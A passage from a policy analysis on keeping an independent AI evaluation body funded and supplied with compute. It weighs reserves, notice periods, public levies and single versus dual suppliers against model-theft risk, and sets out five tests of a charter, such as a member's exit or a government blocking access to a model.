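The endowment would reduce fear the most, because donors who can't take their money back have little power over the budget. It would cost nearly 5 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its October rate, which the founders could afford together but probably wouldn't pay. A reserve to cover two years of spending would cost $300 million. It would give the body time to find new money, though it wouldn't make the body permanently independent.

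Prepayment protects the body from price increases, but the supplier still controls the machines. The body could deposit the money with a neutral party that releases it monthly as the supplier delivers. It would then lose little money if the supplier went bankrupt, although it would still need to find other chips.

Longer notice is probably the cheapest protection against an orderly withdrawal. The body should get more than the 90 days' notice that SpaceX must give Anthropic, and at least as long as it needs to move its work elsewhere. A small user can get longer notice more easily, because a supplier gives up very little by setting aside 1,000 GPUs for a few extra months.

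Public funding can free a body from depending on the companies it judges. METR gets some of its money from Britain's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. A body funded by several governments is safer than one that depends on a single legislature. But public money can be scarce, as with the National AI Research Resource pilot, which relies partly on companies' gifts. A compulsory levy on developers, like the one that funds accounting standards, would provide industry money that no single company could withhold, but it would require a law.

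A new body should first require long notice of withdrawal and build a two-year reserve, then add a second supplier. These measures don't secure access to a developer's model, and money can't replace that access if the developer refuses it. Members can promise access by contract, and governments can require it by law.

### When one supplier is better

Using a single supplier is cheaper because the body doesn't have to pay for spare capacity or maintain its software on two systems. That saving may justify relying on one supplier for a one-year pilot that could stop for a few months without harm.

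Security is a more serious argument, because every site that holds an unreleased model is another target. In May 2026 attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, and METR then closed old infrastructure because it gave attackers more ways in. If each site has a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, a second site raises the risk of theft by about 1 percentage point. It also lowers the risk of a complete loss of compute by 7.4 points, so it is worthwhile only if a theft would be less than about seven times as harmful as losing all compute. The harm from theft could be well above that threshold for dangerous models, because nobody can take back a stolen model.

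The body can avoid much of this conflict by using both suppliers for public models but keeping unreleased models at only one. The other supplier would keep a secure, empty site ready, and the body would move sensitive work there only if the first supplier failed.

Supporters of a single supplier can also argue that a company with a stake in the body's success will look after it. An investor made a similar point in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), saying that Hugging Face keeps its developers because it is neutral. This incentive works if users can see favouritism and leave. A supplier that builds frontier models would benefit from a respected safety body, but it might benefit more from lenient tests of its own products.

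An infrastructure company that builds no frontier models would be a better choice, though it may not be fully independent either. Nscale and Lambda, for example, both have large contracts with Anthropic. Relying on a single supplier is therefore easiest to defend if the supplier has many customers and the body could pause its work without endangering anyone.

### Five tests of a charter

A charter's flaws may not show until a supplier or member leaves, so before signing, the founders should work through five events and write down what would happen on each day. The time limits below are judgements that a body could adjust to suit its work.

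1. The compute supplier gives notice. The body passes if its essential tests stop for no more than a week and it has full capacity elsewhere before the notice ends. It should have rehearsed the move within the past year, because software that worked on another system two years ago may no longer run there. A duty to "consult" before withdrawal isn't enough.

2. The largest member quits. If that member pays 40 per cent of a $150 million budget, the body loses $60 million a year. It passes if it can continue its essential tests for two years without raising other members' fees, which would take $120 million from the reserve. The departing member must also announce its exit and keep giving the body access to models already on sale for another year. A charter with a silent exit, like the one in METR's pilot, fails.

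3. A member is bought. To pass, the charter must deny the buyer other members' confidential information from the day of the sale and prevent it from gaining extra votes. The buyer then has 30 days to accept the member's existing duties in writing or leave on the terms for any departing member. The same deadline should apply if someone buys the body's compute supplier. Public assurances like Nvidia's are welcome, but they should be in the contract.

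4. A government blocks access to a model. No charter can override a lawful order, so the pass mark has to be modest. Tests of every other model continue, and within ten days staff who may lawfully use the blocked model take over its tests, if the developer still offers it to anyone. The body lists the model as "not tested", never as "passed". It should ask the government in advance for a licence that covers its evaluators, and keep earlier results where the law allows.

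5. The body finds fault with its main funder. It passes if it publishes on its usual schedule, gives the funder only the usual chance to correct mistakes, and loses no money or compute for two years afterwards. Outsiders can compare how long the body takes to publish reports on its funder and on other members, and how much it redacts in each. If it has never criticised the funder, an independent reviewer should read the findings it held back before anyone gives it a pass.
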